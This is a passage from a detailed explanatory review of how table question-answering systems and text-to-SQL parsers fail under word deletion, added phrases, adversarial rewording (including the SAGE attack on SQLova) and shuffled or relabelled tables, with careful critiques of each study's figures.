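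A system can easily learn to associate "gold" with "first" from answers alone, because medal tables usually list the nation with the most golds at the top.

"Previous" is just as important to the program, but every word's score for it is zero. The network also chooses it when the question is empty, so there is no difference to divide among the words. With this baseline, the attributions show only how the question changes the program, not what the table alone determines.

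### Five tokens, or none

Mudrakarta and colleagues used the scores for individual questions to design a test on the whole validation set. They ranked words by how often each got the highest score in a question, then deleted all but the top few words from the questions and measured accuracy again. When they kept just five tokens, Neural Programmer retained more than half its accuracy, still answering at least 17% of all questions correctly. The five were "many", "number", "total", "after" and the marker for a matching cell.

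This is an extreme form of overstability. But three of the five tokens are good clues that a question asks for a count, and a person who saw only "many" would also guess a count. In Neelakantan and colleagues' analysis, 30.7% of the system's right answers were counts.

The deletion also left some of the deleted words' meaning in the input. "How many medals did Russia win?" shrinks to "many" and a marker, but the network still receives the column-match numbers, which indicate which columns matched the original question.

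A fairer measure would use the accuracy with no question as its baseline, since that accuracy may be above zero. For the image system, it was 44.3% of full accuracy. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) makes a similar correction in its word-deletion tests by counting only performance above chance. If Neural Programmer could answer, say, 5% of questions correctly from the table alone, a score of 17% would mean that it had kept 42% of the accuracy that the question added.

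Mudrakarta and colleagues examined the programs the network produces for an empty question, which they call table-specific default programs. For the 320 tables they list, the network produced only 20 different sequences of operations, and two of these covered 177 tables. The most common was reset, reset, maximum, print, typically for tables with columns such as "points" and "position". The second was reset, previous, maximum, print, and the column names that led to it included "rank", "gold", "silver", "bronze" and "nation".

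A plausible reason for the "previous" in that second program is that many medal tables end with a row of totals, which any search for a maximum would return unless "previous" removed it first. But the network picks its operations from the column names without access to the cells, so it can't detect whether a table has such a row. The medal table used here has no totals row, and its last row is Poland. If Poland had won the most golds, "previous" would discard it before any comparison, and even a correct maximum would return the wrong nation.

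On average, 36.9% of the operations that the network chose for real questions matched the default for that table. Mudrakarta and colleagues take this as a sign that the network "relies significantly on the table", but most of the overlap could come from two steps at which most programs are alike. Nearly all the default programs end in "print", as do 69.3% of the programs behind right answers in Neelakantan and colleagues' analysis. If that share holds for all real programs, agreement on the last of the four steps would supply about 17 of the 36.9 points. Every default also starts with "reset", which fills the unused steps of real programs. Seven of Neelakantan and colleagues' eleven example programs start with it too, and if that is typical, the first step supplies another 16 points. The misplaced "previous" on medal tables is better evidence that the table triggers habitual choices.

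### Deleting small words and adding empty phrases

If the network relies on the wrong words, changes that people consider irrelevant should change its answers. Mudrakarta and colleagues first deleted stop words, such as "the", "of" and "is", from the questions the system had answered correctly. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 28.5%. Because they did not change the other questions, no new correct answers could offset the losses, so the robustness accuracy is 28.5/33.5, or 85%.

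In one example, "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operation "next", and deleting it led to a wrong answer. Real users type queries like "top ethnicity", so this weakness would matter in practice. However, the hand-made list of stop words includes "only", and deleting that word can change a question's meaning. On the medal table, three nations won bronze medals, but only one of them won nothing else. This may explain a few of the answers lost after deletion.

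The next test added words to the questions. Mudrakarta and colleagues listed the words that most often triggered each operation and looked for triggers that made no sense. For example, "not" was a trigger for "next", "last" and "minimum", and "many" was one for "previous". They combined such words into four phrases that add nothing to a question's meaning. They also made two control phrases from words with low scores, and tried every phrase before and after each question.

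| Phrase | Accuracy when placed before | Accuracy when placed after |
|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| if its all the same | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| in not many words | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| one way or another | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| please answer (control) | 32.3% | 30.7% |
| do you know (control) | 31.2% | 29.5% |

The much-quoted accuracy of 3.3% in this test is the share of questions that the system answered correctly under all eight attacks. It answered 27.1% correctly under all four control phrases. No single phrase brought accuracy anywhere near 3.3%. Accuracy averaged 17.7% over the eight attacks, about half the original accuracy, and 30.9% over the four controls.

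Counting a question as correct only if the system answers every variant correctly makes any set of changes look more destructive. If eight changes each left a random 90% of the right answers intact, only 43% would remain correct under all eight. The comparison between 3.3% and 27.1% is also uneven, because the first figure comes from eight attacks and the second from only four controls. Mudrakarta and colleagues report a fairer figure for the first two phrases alone, which also make four variants and reduced accuracy to 5.6%. The large difference from the controls therefore remains when the number of variants is equal.

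The attack phrases may also lower accuracy simply because they are strange. Trivia questions rarely end with "in not a lot of words", and a network may fail on any input unlike its training data. The controls, meant to rule this out, do so only partly because they are two or three words long, while the attacks are four to six. The image system was tested with a better-matched pair. Its accuracy fell from 61.1% to 49.8% with the four-word control "answer this for me" and to 32.5% with the four-word attack "in not many words". Length doesn't explain that difference, but this is a different system, and the attack is arguably still the odder phrase.

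Phrases made from words with high attribution scores reduced accuracy far more than phrases made from low-scoring words, so the scores must reflect something real about the network. All six phrases also reduced accuracy more when placed after the question than before it. Neural Programmer chooses its operations partly from the state of the network after the last word, which may give later words more influence.

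The two kinds of failure can occur together. The network is overstable because it ignores most of the question, and it is oversensitive to a few words because they strongly affect its answer wherever they occur.

### Altered tables, and a fragile system

Mudrakarta and colleagues tested how often shortcuts like "first" produced the right answers by running Neural Programmer on the altered tables that Pasupat and Liang had generated to filter out spurious programs. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%, a net loss of 31% of the right answers. A similar share of the model's right answers on baseball tables, 29%, came from unmarked cells, although the agreement may be a coincidence.

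Mudrakarta and colleagues call this a row-reordering attack, which is slightly misleading. The altered tables keep sorted columns in order but change the values, so the test probably misses some reliance on row order and also catches failures unrelated to it. Zhou and colleagues later moved the relevant rows and columns, and in every system they tested, results changed more often on questions with comparison words such as "least".

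All these results come from one trained copy of a weak system. Neelakantan and colleagues had trained 15 copies that differed only in their random starting values. A single copy answered 34.1% of the validation questions correctly, but for 50.5% of the questions, at least one of the 15 copies was right. Which questions a copy gets right therefore depends partly on its starting values, and another copy might well have different triggers. Neural Programmer also scored 53% on its training questions, which suggests that it had learned many details that don't apply to new tables.

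This limits what the tests can show about other systems, but they still show that many of Neural Programmer's right answers rested on bad reasons. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote that they believed other models might share these weaknesses, but they tested no other table system.

### What is known about language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated these tests on language models that answer questions about tables. The closest is probably *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* (Borisova, Barth and colleagues, 2025), which computed word scores for two language models on six examples. The correct answer to one question about a financial table was "decrease of $94.1". Mistral-Nemo got it right, and its high scores were on the relevant year columns. Llama 3 got it wrong, and its high scores were mainly at the start and end of the prompt and on the row name in the question.

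Six examples can't establish much, and Borisova and colleagues didn't delete the high-scoring words to see whether the answers changed. Their method multiplies each input by its gradient, computed only at the real input, so it has the levelling-off problem that integrated gradients was designed to solve. They mention this as one reason so few words got high scores.

In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights different parts of its input. They examined 16 models, and one of their examples is the question "which nation won the most gold medals?" In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, attention concentrated on the answer, "China", and on the header "Gold". This looks better than Neural Programmer's program, which never used the Gold column, but attention on the right cell doesn't show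 how the model found it. The model could have compared the numbers, used the cell's position or recalled the answer from memory.

Wang and colleagues also blocked attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking it in either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points, so the models depend heavily on the table. They didn't block attention to individual question words. In *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2024) found that larger shifts in attention went with larger losses of accuracy, but they altered the tables, not the questions.

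Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted words from another kind of question, removing all nouns from tests of whether one sentence follows from another. On MNLI, an older crowdsourced benchmark, every system that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% of its above-chance performance. On ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool strong models, the same systems kept only 14% to 29%. Because the result depended so much on the benchmark, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that such robustness is better evidence about the benchmark than about the model. The same may be true of the five-token result, which could partly reflect how many questions in WikiTableQuestions ask for a count.

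Their experiment also showed that deleting words can bias a model towards one answer, which can distort the results of this kind of test. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items. It kept 22% of its above-chance performance before correcting for this bias, and 49% after.

*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting stop words and punctuation consistently lowered language models' scores on a test of general knowledge and a test of long texts. Recent models therefore also lose some accuracy without stop words, not just weak systems like Neural Programmer.

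It is less clear that integrated gradients would work on these models. Most language models never see a blank input during training, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that they have not learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. According to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), unnatural inputs near the baseline can dominate the scores, and the method "performs poorly for LLMs". But *GrAInS* (2025) found it the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared. Because these findings conflict, anyone repeating the study would have to check the scores by deleting or replacing words, as Mudrakarta and colleagues did.

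It would also need new phrases, because a model trained to follow instructions could reasonably take "in not many words" as a request for a short answer rather than as filler.

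## Rewriting the question without changing its meaning

The phrases that made Neural Programmer fail were odd additions to a question. A more natural test is to reword the question itself. If a system can answer "Which nation earned the most gold medals?" but fails on "Who came away with the most golds?", its correct answer to the first question probably depended on the wording.

The hard part is keeping the correct answer the same. The answer to the WikiSQL question "What is the bronze value associated with ranks over 5?" is 1, from Poland's row. Changing "over" to "higher than" could change the answer, because many people would take "ranks higher than 5" to mean the nations placed better than fifth. A system that returned the bronze values of Russia, France, Hungary and Ukraine would have read the new question sensibly, so marking it wrong would not show that it had failed to understand.

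Zhu and colleagues point out that this problem barely arises with images, because people don't notice tiny changes to pixels. In a question, every changed word is noticeable, and one word can reverse the meaning.

| Rewording of the gold-medal question | Same meaning? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who came away with the most golds? | Yes | Russia |
| Which nation earned the most medals? | No | Russia |
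| Which nations earned the fewest gold medals? | No | Ukraine, Bulgaria, Poland |
| How many gold medals did the leading nation earn? | No | 2 |

The second row shows that an unchanged answer doesn't guarantee an unchanged meaning. Somebody has to read the questions.

### How SAGE writes a question

Zhu and colleagues built SAGE, a program that writes new questions to fool SQLova, the WikiSQL parser that reads only the question and the column headers. SAGE is a white-box attack, meaning it uses SQLova's gradients to search for failures.

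Such a search needs a number that shows how close SQLova is to a mistake. SQLova gives a probability to each possible entry in each slot of the query, such as the column or the aggregate. Zhu and colleagues add up a penalty over the correct entries:

L_adv = −Σ log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that SQLova assigns to a correct entry. An entry with probability 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, while one with probability 0.1 adds 0.1. The attacker therefore looks for questions that make the sum small.

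The simplest change is to replace one word. Multiplying the gradient of L_adv by the difference between the new and old word vectors gives a quick estimate of how much the replacement would lower L_adv. As baselines for SAGE, Zhu and colleagues tried replacements from the whole vocabulary and then from only the ten nearest neighbours of the original word.

SAGE instead writes a whole new question from the correct SQL query. It first replaces the names and numbers in the query's conditions with placeholders. For the bronze question, the condition "Rank > 5" becomes "Rank > [entity]", and SAGE puts the 5 back after writing the question. A similar generator included all the required names and numbers in 99% of its questions when it used placeholders, compared with only 69% when it didn't.

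A small neural network then turns the query into a question, one word at a time. It represents each query as a random point near a central value, so similar queries have overlapping representations. This overlap helps the network write natural questions for queries that were not in its training data.

Nothing so far rewards the network for staying close to the original question, so Zhu and colleagues score each candidate question with SIMILE, an automatic measure that compares the vectors of two sentences. The training penalty is 1 minus the similarity, averaged over a set of candidates, with more weight on those the network is more likely to generate.

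The last step is to pass SQLova's L_adv back to the question writer. This is awkward because the writer picks one word at each position, and a choice between separate words has no useful gradient. Gumbel-Softmax gets around the problem with a smooth approximation. If πᵢ is the writer's probability for word i, the approximation gives that word the weight

exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

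where gᵢ is random noise and τ controls how sharp the choice is. Suppose that two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and that the noise is zero. With τ = 1, the weights are also 0.6 and 0.4. With τ = 0.1, the first word gets a weight of 0.98, which is nearly a definite choice. SAGE gives SQLova the definite word but uses the gradient of the smooth version to adjust the writer.

The total training loss is the writer's ordinary loss, plus 0.8 times the similarity penalty, plus 0.1 times L_adv. Leaving out L_adv gives a version that rewords questions without being trained to fool SQLova.

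### Flip rates and validity

Zhu and colleagues ran the attacks on the WikiSQL test set. They measured the share of new questions for which SQLova wrote the wrong query (the query flip rate) and the share for which it gave the wrong answer (the answer flip rate). Three annotators also judged 100 questions from each method for validity, meaning whether each called for the same query as the original.

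| Method | Query flip rate | Answer flip rate | SIMILE score | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap in any word | 49.46% | 41.23% | 87.35 | 20.3% |
| Swap in a nearest neighbour | 23.80% | 18.23% | 93.30 | 64.0% |
| SAGE | 17.61% | 14.46% | 82.38 | 78.7% |
| SAGE without the attack | 7.76% | 6.14% | 84.32 | 90.3% |

The most "successful" attack mostly produced questions with a different meaning or none at all. The word swaps still scored higher than SAGE's questions on automatic similarity, because changing one word leaves nearly all the others the same. A high score on this measure is therefore poor evidence that two questions mean the same thing.

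In their flip-rate formula, Zhu and colleagues call a question "valid" as long as it contains all the required names and numbers. They don't say whether a flip can include a question that SQLova had already got wrong. A smaller version of SQLova wrote the wrong query for 21.0% of the original test questions, but its flip rate on SAGE's questions was only 16.55%. If old errors count, SAGE's questions were easier than the ones people had written. The word "flip" suggests that only new errors count, which is the more charitable reading.

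Even on that reading, the figures don't show how many valid questions made SQLova fail. The annotators judged a sample of all the questions, whether or not SQLova had failed on them. If 21.3% of SAGE's questions were invalid and 17.61% caused a flip, every flip could have come from an invalid question. The share of questions that were valid and caused a flip is at least the flip rate plus the validity rate minus 100% (or zero, if that is negative), and at most the smaller of the two rates.

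| Method | Invalid | Possible share of valid flips | Share if validity and flips were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap in any word | 79.7% | 0 to 20.3% | 10.0% |
| Swap in a nearest neighbour | 36.0% | 0 to 23.8% | 15.2% |
| SAGE | 21.3% | 0 to 17.6% | 13.9% |
| SAGE without the attack | 9.7% | 0 to 7.8% | 7.0% |

None of the four methods is guaranteed to produce even one valid flip. In the last column, nearest-neighbour swaps do slightly better than SAGE, which doesn't support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that SAGE produces the most "real" adversarial questions of all the methods.

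Validity and flips are probably related, though. A system that reads well should write a different query when a question's meaning changes, so invalid questions should cause more flips than valid ones. Adding the attack to SAGE raised the flip rate by 9.9 points and the invalid share by 11.6 points. If SQLova failed on SAGE's valid questions only as often as on the plain rewordings, 7.76% of the time, valid flips would make up 6.1% of all SAGE's questions. To account for the remaining flips, SQLova would have to fail on 54% of the invalid questions, which is quite possible, since the corresponding figure for any-word swaps is between 37% and 62%. The attack may therefore reveal few weaknesses beyond those that ordinary rewording exposes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack and the goal of validity somewhat conflict.

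The validity figures are also less exact than they look. The percentages seem to be shares of individual judgements, since 100 questions can't give 78.7% but 236 of 300 judgements can. The samples are small enough that sampling error could be several points either way. Judging 100 of the questions that had caused flips would have been far more informative for the same amount of work.

The published figures imply that at least 30% of the any-word swaps were invalid and still didn't change SQLova's query. For example, SQLova wrote the same query for "What is the sum of wins downs 1999?" as for the original question. This looks like overstability, although a person might well guess that "downs" in this nonsensical question was a slip for "after".

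### "How many wins have a year later than 1999?"

Zhu and colleagues' example of a successful attack shows how hard these cases are to judge. SAGE rewrote "What is the sum of wins after 1999?" as "How many wins have a year later than 1999?", and SQLova changed its query from a sum to a count. At least two of the three annotators judged the new question valid.

If a team won 3, 5 and 4 games in three seasons after 1999, the sum is 12 and the count is 3. The sum is the sensible answer for that table, but counting the rows would be correct in a table with one row per win, which the phrase "wins that have a year" suggests. SQLova receives the header "Wins" but none of the cells, so it cannot distinguish between the two kinds of table. The annotators could also compare the new wording with the original, which contained the word "sum", while SQLova received only the new wording.

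SQLova failed more clearly on a question generated by the version of SAGE without the attack, "What is the sum of wins in the year later than 1999?" The grammar is clumsy, but the question contains the word "sum", and SQLova again predicted a count. When another generator produced "How many wins in the years after 1999?", SQLova correctly predicted a sum. Its predictions seem to depend on small details around the word "year".

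The attack tests how SQLova turns questions into SQL queries. It can't test reasoning over the table's contents, because the database does that when it runs the query. SAGE's answer flip rate is 3 points below its query flip rate because some wrong queries still return the right answer.

### People rewriting questions against a live system

The ROBUT benchmark of Zhao and colleagues covers systems that read the table's cells. Fifteen graduate students wrote its new questions while seeing live answers from TaBERT-small, a table-reading model related to BERT, and had to find rewordings that could change those answers. For word-level rewrites, they focused on the key entities in the question, for example by using a synonym. For sentence-level rewrites, they changed the question's structure but kept its meaning.

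Zhao and colleagues had earlier found that systems trained on WikiTableQuestions were likely to fail when a counting question began with "what is the quantity of" instead of the usual "how many". They don't report a failure rate for this change, but the finding fits Neural Programmer's heavy reliance on the word "many".

They then gave the rewritten questions to five other systems. Each entry in the table shows answer accuracy before and after rewriting.

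| System | WikiTableQuestions, word-level | WikiTableQuestions, sentence-level | WikiSQL, word-level | WikiSQL, sentence-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 45.6% → 38.6% | 45.6% → 41.1% | 82.7% → 58.9% | 79.3% → 66.7% |
| TableFormer | 49.5% → 42.7% | 49.6% → 44.0% | 82.1% → 57.0% | 76.8% → 64.5% |
| TAPEX | 54.7% → 49.2% | 54.8% → 49.5% | 85.8% → 64.2% | 81.6% → 68.7% |
| OmniTab | 58.0% → 54.1% | 58.2% → 55.4% | 84.7% → 64.3% | 80.6% → 70.1% |
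| GPT-3 | 41.2% → 40.3% | 41.0% → 40.5% | 76.3% → 72.2% | 75.0% → 72.6% |

Scores on WikiSQL were higher than on WikiTableQuestions but much more fragile. This is probably because many WikiSQL questions use the exact words of a header or cell, so a system can do well by matching strings, but replacing an entity with a synonym breaks the match.

These rewrites were probably better than SAGE's. Two evaluators rated samples of 100, and 96% of the word-level and 94% of the sentence-level rewrites averaged at least 4 out of 5. The ratings measure general quality, which isn't quite the same as validity, but they allow a rough check. On WikiTableQuestions, TAPAS's robustness accuracy for word-level rewrites was 77.8%, so it lost right answers on 10.1% of all questions. It gained right answers on another 3.1%. Even if the 4% of weaker rewrites all changed the correct answer and each made TAPAS lose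 a right answer, good rewrites would still account for about 6 of the 10 percentage points lost. This result is therefore much stronger evidence than SAGE's flip rates.

The same check gives less support to the results for GPT-3. It lost right answers on about 2.6% of the questions, which is within the share of weaker rewrites. On its sample of 200 word-level rewrites, it lost about five right answers and gained about three. So there is no good evidence that rewording hurt GPT-3 on WikiTableQuestions.

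Zhao and colleagues conclude that large language models are more robust, partly because GPT-3 had not been trained on these datasets and their shortcuts. They may well be right, but their method of collecting questions also favoured GPT-3. The annotators looked for rewordings that fooled a small version of TaBERT, a model from the BERT family. TAPAS and TableFormer, which belong to the same family, did worst on most of the tests. TAPEX and OmniTab, which use BART, mostly did better, and GPT-3, the least similar to TaBERT, did best. A fair comparison would also have included rewordings written to fool GPT-3.

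### Where the wording matters

Text-to-SQL researchers had already studied which kinds of rewording cause errors. In *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*, Gan, Chen and colleagues suspected that parsers relied on matching words in the question to the names of tables and columns, so they had people replace those words with synonyms in questions from the Spider benchmark. *Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended this to nine kinds of rewording.

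Chang and colleagues first had crowdworkers reword 100 Spider questions in five ways each, and experts found that only 270 of the 500 versions kept the original meaning. The researchers then used a language model, OPT, to produce many more versions and a second model to filter out those whose meaning had changed. SQL experts reviewed the remainder and accepted 63%.

Even some accepted rewordings change the question's meaning. One of the paper's examples changes "Find all airlines that have at least 10 flights" to "Show the number of airlines that have at least ten flights", which asks for a count instead of a list. Another replaces teachers "whose hometown is not" a certain place with teachers "who were not born in" it, though people often have a hometown that isn't their birthplace.

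The best parser in the study was PICARD, which uses the language model T5 and rejects invalid SQL as it generates a query. Its average accuracy over the nine kinds of rewording fell from 76.0% to 65.0%, but the results for each kind are more useful. Accuracy before rewording differs between kinds because each applies to a different set of questions.

| What the rewording changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
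|---|---|---|
| General sentence structure only (control group) | 79.6% | 78.3% |
| Words for SQL operations, replaced with synonyms | 72.6% | 66.3% |
| Column names, replaced with synonyms | 71.0% | 57.2% |
| Column names, implied by the phrasing | 86.9% | 64.9% |
| Names or numbers from the data, written differently | 72.5% | 53.0% |

PICARD handled new sentence structures well as long as the key words remained, but it had much more trouble when a column name was removed. For example, one question about the three youngest winners began with "Who", which implies the column of winners' names, but PICARD chose the column of their ages. This pattern of errors suggests that PICARD uses word matching as a shortcut, which the overall drop of 11 points could not show by itself. Some invalid questions probably remain in every group, but they are unlikely to explain such a large difference from the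 control group.

A system can also pass a rewording test by ignoring the changed words. *GLARE* (2026) compares a fine-tuned language model with a simple pattern matcher that looks for key words. The paper explains that the pattern matcher coped well with changes in syntax because it never used syntax.

Chang and colleagues tested whether models respond to small changes in meaning by making edits that changed both the question and the correct query, such as replacing "more than" with "at least". PICARD's average accuracy fell only from 76.3% to 74.0%, so it usually handled the edits correctly. But it made errors with some numbers. When "3 youngest winners" became "8 youngest winners", its query selected winners aged 8.

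### Tests of language models since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated ROBUT's question tests on newer language models. The 2025 survey *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* mentions ROBUT for rewritten questions in its discussion of robustness, but the other tests it describes there change the tables. The recent evidence on rewording comes from text-to-SQL.

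*Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth, 2025) used a language model to write ten new questions for the correct SQL query of each of 1,000 Spider questions. The same model then turned the new questions back into SQL. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 77.1% on the original questions to 66.9% on the new ones, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 77.4% to 65.2%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 62.9% to 42.5%.

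Each model answered questions it had written itself, so the small model's larger drop could mean that it reads worse, writes worse, or both. The main check on validity was a similarity score between sentence vectors. Based on expert annotation, Safarzadeh and colleagues treat scores above 0.6 as reliable, and more than 98% of the new questions passed. But the rivals of SAGE that had the worst validity had scored best on SIMILE, a measure of the same general type.

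Some of the printed examples do change what the question asks for. One original question asks for each continent's id, name and number of countries. The new version is "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" A system could answer that perfectly well without the id, but its result would not match the reference. Another original asks for the maker of the oldest car and the year, and all the new versions shown ask only for the maker. (Its similarity score was 0.53, so it falls below the threshold.)

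Superlatives seem to cause particular trouble. On Spider queries that sort their results, a common way to find the most or the earliest of something, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 74.8% to 46.8%. On other Spider queries, it fell only from 77.8% to 72.5%. The model may be weaker on questions like the gold-medal one, or this kind of query may be harder to describe accurately. Nobody seems to have checked the failures by hand to find out which.

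On BIRD, the same model lost about 4 points on questions that required linking two tables and nothing on simpler ones, possibly because many original BIRD questions are unclear. A model given the correct query can write a clearer question, which may offset some of the harm from unfamiliar wording. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey from November 2026, repeats the 10-point drop on Spider as evidence of "substantial robustness deficits", but that conclusion is too general given the results on BIRD.

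Safarzadeh and colleagues also ran a control that most such studies lack. They gave GPT-4o-mini each original question ten times, with some randomness in its output. It was right on 76.0% of attempts and got 81.3% of the questions right at least once. With ten different wordings of each question, it was right on 67.1% of attempts and got 84.6% of the questions right at least once. Failures on questions it could sometimes answer therefore made up 5.3% of attempts with fixed wording and 17.5% with varied wording. Chance explains some of the instability, but changes in wording (including the faulty ones) added a good deal more.

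### Searching until something fails

*Beyond Static Rules* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most dramatic figures. Its method is also called SAGE but is unrelated to the earlier one. A language model proposes a reason why a system might fail on a question it has answered correctly. The model then rewrites the question or the database column descriptions to test that idea, and a second copy of the model checks that the correct answer should stay the same. The method records what has worked and tries again if the system still answers correctly.

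GPT-4o's accuracy on BIRD fell from 65.4% to 22.4% after one round of this. By changing only the questions and their accompanying hints, the search made Gemma 3, an open model from Google, fail on 73.75% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

These figures measure whether a search can find at least one version that fails, not how often a user's rewording would cause a failure. With three ideas per question and three rounds, the search could try up to nine versions. As with the eight attacks on Neural Programmer, small chances of failure add up over many tries. Some failures could also come from an invalid rewrite that passed the check or a random error by the model. Wang and colleagues don't report what happens when the model gets the original question nine times.

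The 10% is only an illustration, but it is close to the checker's measured rate of disagreement with people. On 100 sampled cases, the automatic checker agreed with the majority of three human judges 89.3% of the time. GPT-5.1, a stronger model, accepted 96.5% of the question rewrites that the checker had accepted. Neither check looked specifically at the versions that caused failures, where invalid rewrites are most likely to be found. The instructions also encouraged the rewriting model to introduce "ambiguity" while keeping the correct answer the same, but a truly ambiguous question may have more than one reasonable answer.

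Carefully checking the rewrites solves only part of the problem. In *SQLStructEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) manually checked rewordings of 200 Spider questions and collected ten queries from each model for every version. They then compared each model's most common query form across versions. At least one rewording changed this form on 90% of the questions for GPT-5-mini and on 19.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

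A change in a query's form isn't necessarily an error, since counting a different column can often give the same result. Some of the changes could also be due to chance, since even with the wording fixed, GPT-5-mini's most common form accounted for only 65% of its usable queries on average. The experiment shows that wording affects how these models build queries, much more for some models than for others. The reported results don't include how often rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one.

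## Rearranging and relabelling the table

An experimenter can also keep the question the same and rearrange the table. Moving Poland's row to the top or the Total column to the far left does not change the facts in the medal table. The answer to "Which nation earned the most gold medals?" is still Russia, so a system that now gives a different answer is oversensitive. Shuffling avoids the main difficulty of rewording, because nobody has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

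A few questions, though, are about the layout itself. The answer to "Which nation is at the top of the table?" changes when Russia's row moves from the top. If questions like this stay in the test, a system that answers them correctly will look fragile because its answers change.

### Questions that depend on order

For FREB-TQA, Zhou and colleagues dropped every question that contained one of 13 words, including "first", "last", "top", "next" and "after". This removed about 10% of the questions in WikiTableQuestions and 3% of those in TAT-QA. In *The Power of Order* (2026), Dong, Chen and colleagues used keywords only to find candidates, which people then checked. This removed 3.0% of the questions in WikiTableQuestions, none in TAT-QA and 0.6% in FeTaQA, whose answers are full sentences.

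Most of the gap between 10% and 3% probably consists of questions that contain a listed word but don't depend on row order. For example, the answer to "How many games did the team win after 1999?" depends on dates, not on the order of the rows. A word list removes such questions. A human check keeps them, but it covers only the questions that the keywords found. The word list is safer for a shuffling test, because every order-dependent question left in can count as a failure.

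Yang and colleagues found 4 order-dependent questions among 1,800 in SQA, or 0.2%. This is a minimum because they checked only the 125 questions that TAPAS had answered correctly and their own system, which cannot use the order, had got wrong.

No count of shortcut use can be exact, because some questions have two readings. In a table of results in year order, "Who was the last winner?" could refer to the bottom row or the latest year, and these are the same until someone shuffles the rows. Most people would then go by the year. A system that still returns the bottom row has either used a shortcut or read the question differently.

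### A table as a line of text

Most systems that read the cells receive the table as one long line of text. Russia's row becomes something like "Russia | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6", and nothing in it shows which 2 is the number of gold medals. *RoTA* (Zeng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cell containing 26, which could be an age, a score, a rank or a year. To interpret it, the system has to match the cell's position in its row to the same position in the header, which may be hundreds of words earlier.

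Shuffling changes these distances and which cells are neighbours. In the original text, Russia's total of 6 comes right before the unrelated word "France". Shuffling the rows leaves the text of each row intact, while shuffling the columns reorders the cells in every row.

Shuffling a table can change a system's answer for two reasons. The system may have learned a shortcut based on position, such as "the winner is in the first row". Neural Programmer used such a shortcut when it chose "first" for a question about the most gold medals. Alternatively, the system may attempt the right comparison but read the table less accurately when the layout is unfamiliar, which makes it sensitive to order even though it isn't using a shortcut.

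### ROBUT's shuffles and new headers

In ROBUT, Zhao and colleagues tested five systems on shuffled tables, after excluding questions about absolute position. They also had annotators rename column headers with synonyms ("runner-up" became "second place") or abbreviations, and split columns into several. The results below show answer accuracy on WikiTableQuestions before and after each change.

| System | Rows shuffled | Columns shuffled | Headers replaced by synonyms | Headers abbreviated | Column split |
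|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 48.0% → 40.6% | 45.7% → 42.5% | 44.7% → 38.5% | 43.4% → 35.1% | 50.9% → 42.5% |
| TableFormer | 51.0% → 50.9% | 51.2% → 51.0% | 47.0% → 41.1% | 45.3% → 37.1% | 52.5% → 45.0% |
| TAPEX | 56.9% → 45.7% | 54.4% → 48.5% | 54.3% → 48.4% | 50.4% → 44.3% | 61.2% → 47.8% |
| OmniTab | 60.6% → 51.2% | 58.4% → 56.0% | 58.5% → 54.0% | 54.8% → 52.0% | 64.5% → 52.9% |
| GPT-3 | 42.9% → 38.5% | 40.9% → 40.0% | 41.7% → 39.9% | 41.5% → 39.2% | 43.1% → 37.4% |

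Shuffling the rows lowered TAPEX's accuracy by 11.2 points. Its robustness accuracy, the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct, was 71.7%, but it partly offset the loss by correctly answering some questions it had previously got wrong.

One likely cause is the bias towards the first three and last two rows, which Zhao and colleagues had noticed and which a system can learn in training. After a 20-row table is shuffled, an answer that was in one of those five rows has only a one-in-four chance of still being in one of them.

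GPT-3 had no such training and lost 4.4 points, or about nine questions in its sample of 200. The published figures imply that almost none of its wrong answers became right. That would be odd for a model that answers partly at random, so its result warrants more caution than the others.

The renamed headers test whether a system relies on finding the question's words in the header. The systems trained on the benchmark lost between 2.8 and 8.3 points, and GPT-3 lost about 2. Abbreviations hurt TAPAS more than synonyms did, but they are harder to judge, since "Pos." could stand for position or possession. Two evaluators gave 90.5% of the abbreviated headers an average score of at least 4 out of 5. TAPAS lost right answers on about 10.4% of the questions, barely more than the 9.5% of abbreviated headers that scored lower. The gap is wider for synonyms, with right answers lost on 8.4% of the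 questions and 4.5% of the headers scoring below 4.

Splitting a column hurt TAPEX and OmniTab more than any other change, but it can make a question harder as well as less familiar. For example, if annotators replace "Score" in a football table with "Home Team Score" and "Away Team Score", the system has to combine two cells to answer "What was the score?" instead of reading one. Part of TAPEX's 13.4-point drop may therefore reflect this added difficulty.

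Zhao and colleagues also had annotators delete columns that a reader could infer from the others, such as a ranking when the table also lists total points. The systems' scores fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Inserting related columns from other tables lowered scores by between 1.8 points (TAPAS) and 7.0 points (TAPEX). GPT-3 lost 4.5 points with the inserted columns but only 0.9 when the columns were reordered, so the added columns seem to have disrupted it more than reordering did.

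### How TableFormer removes the order

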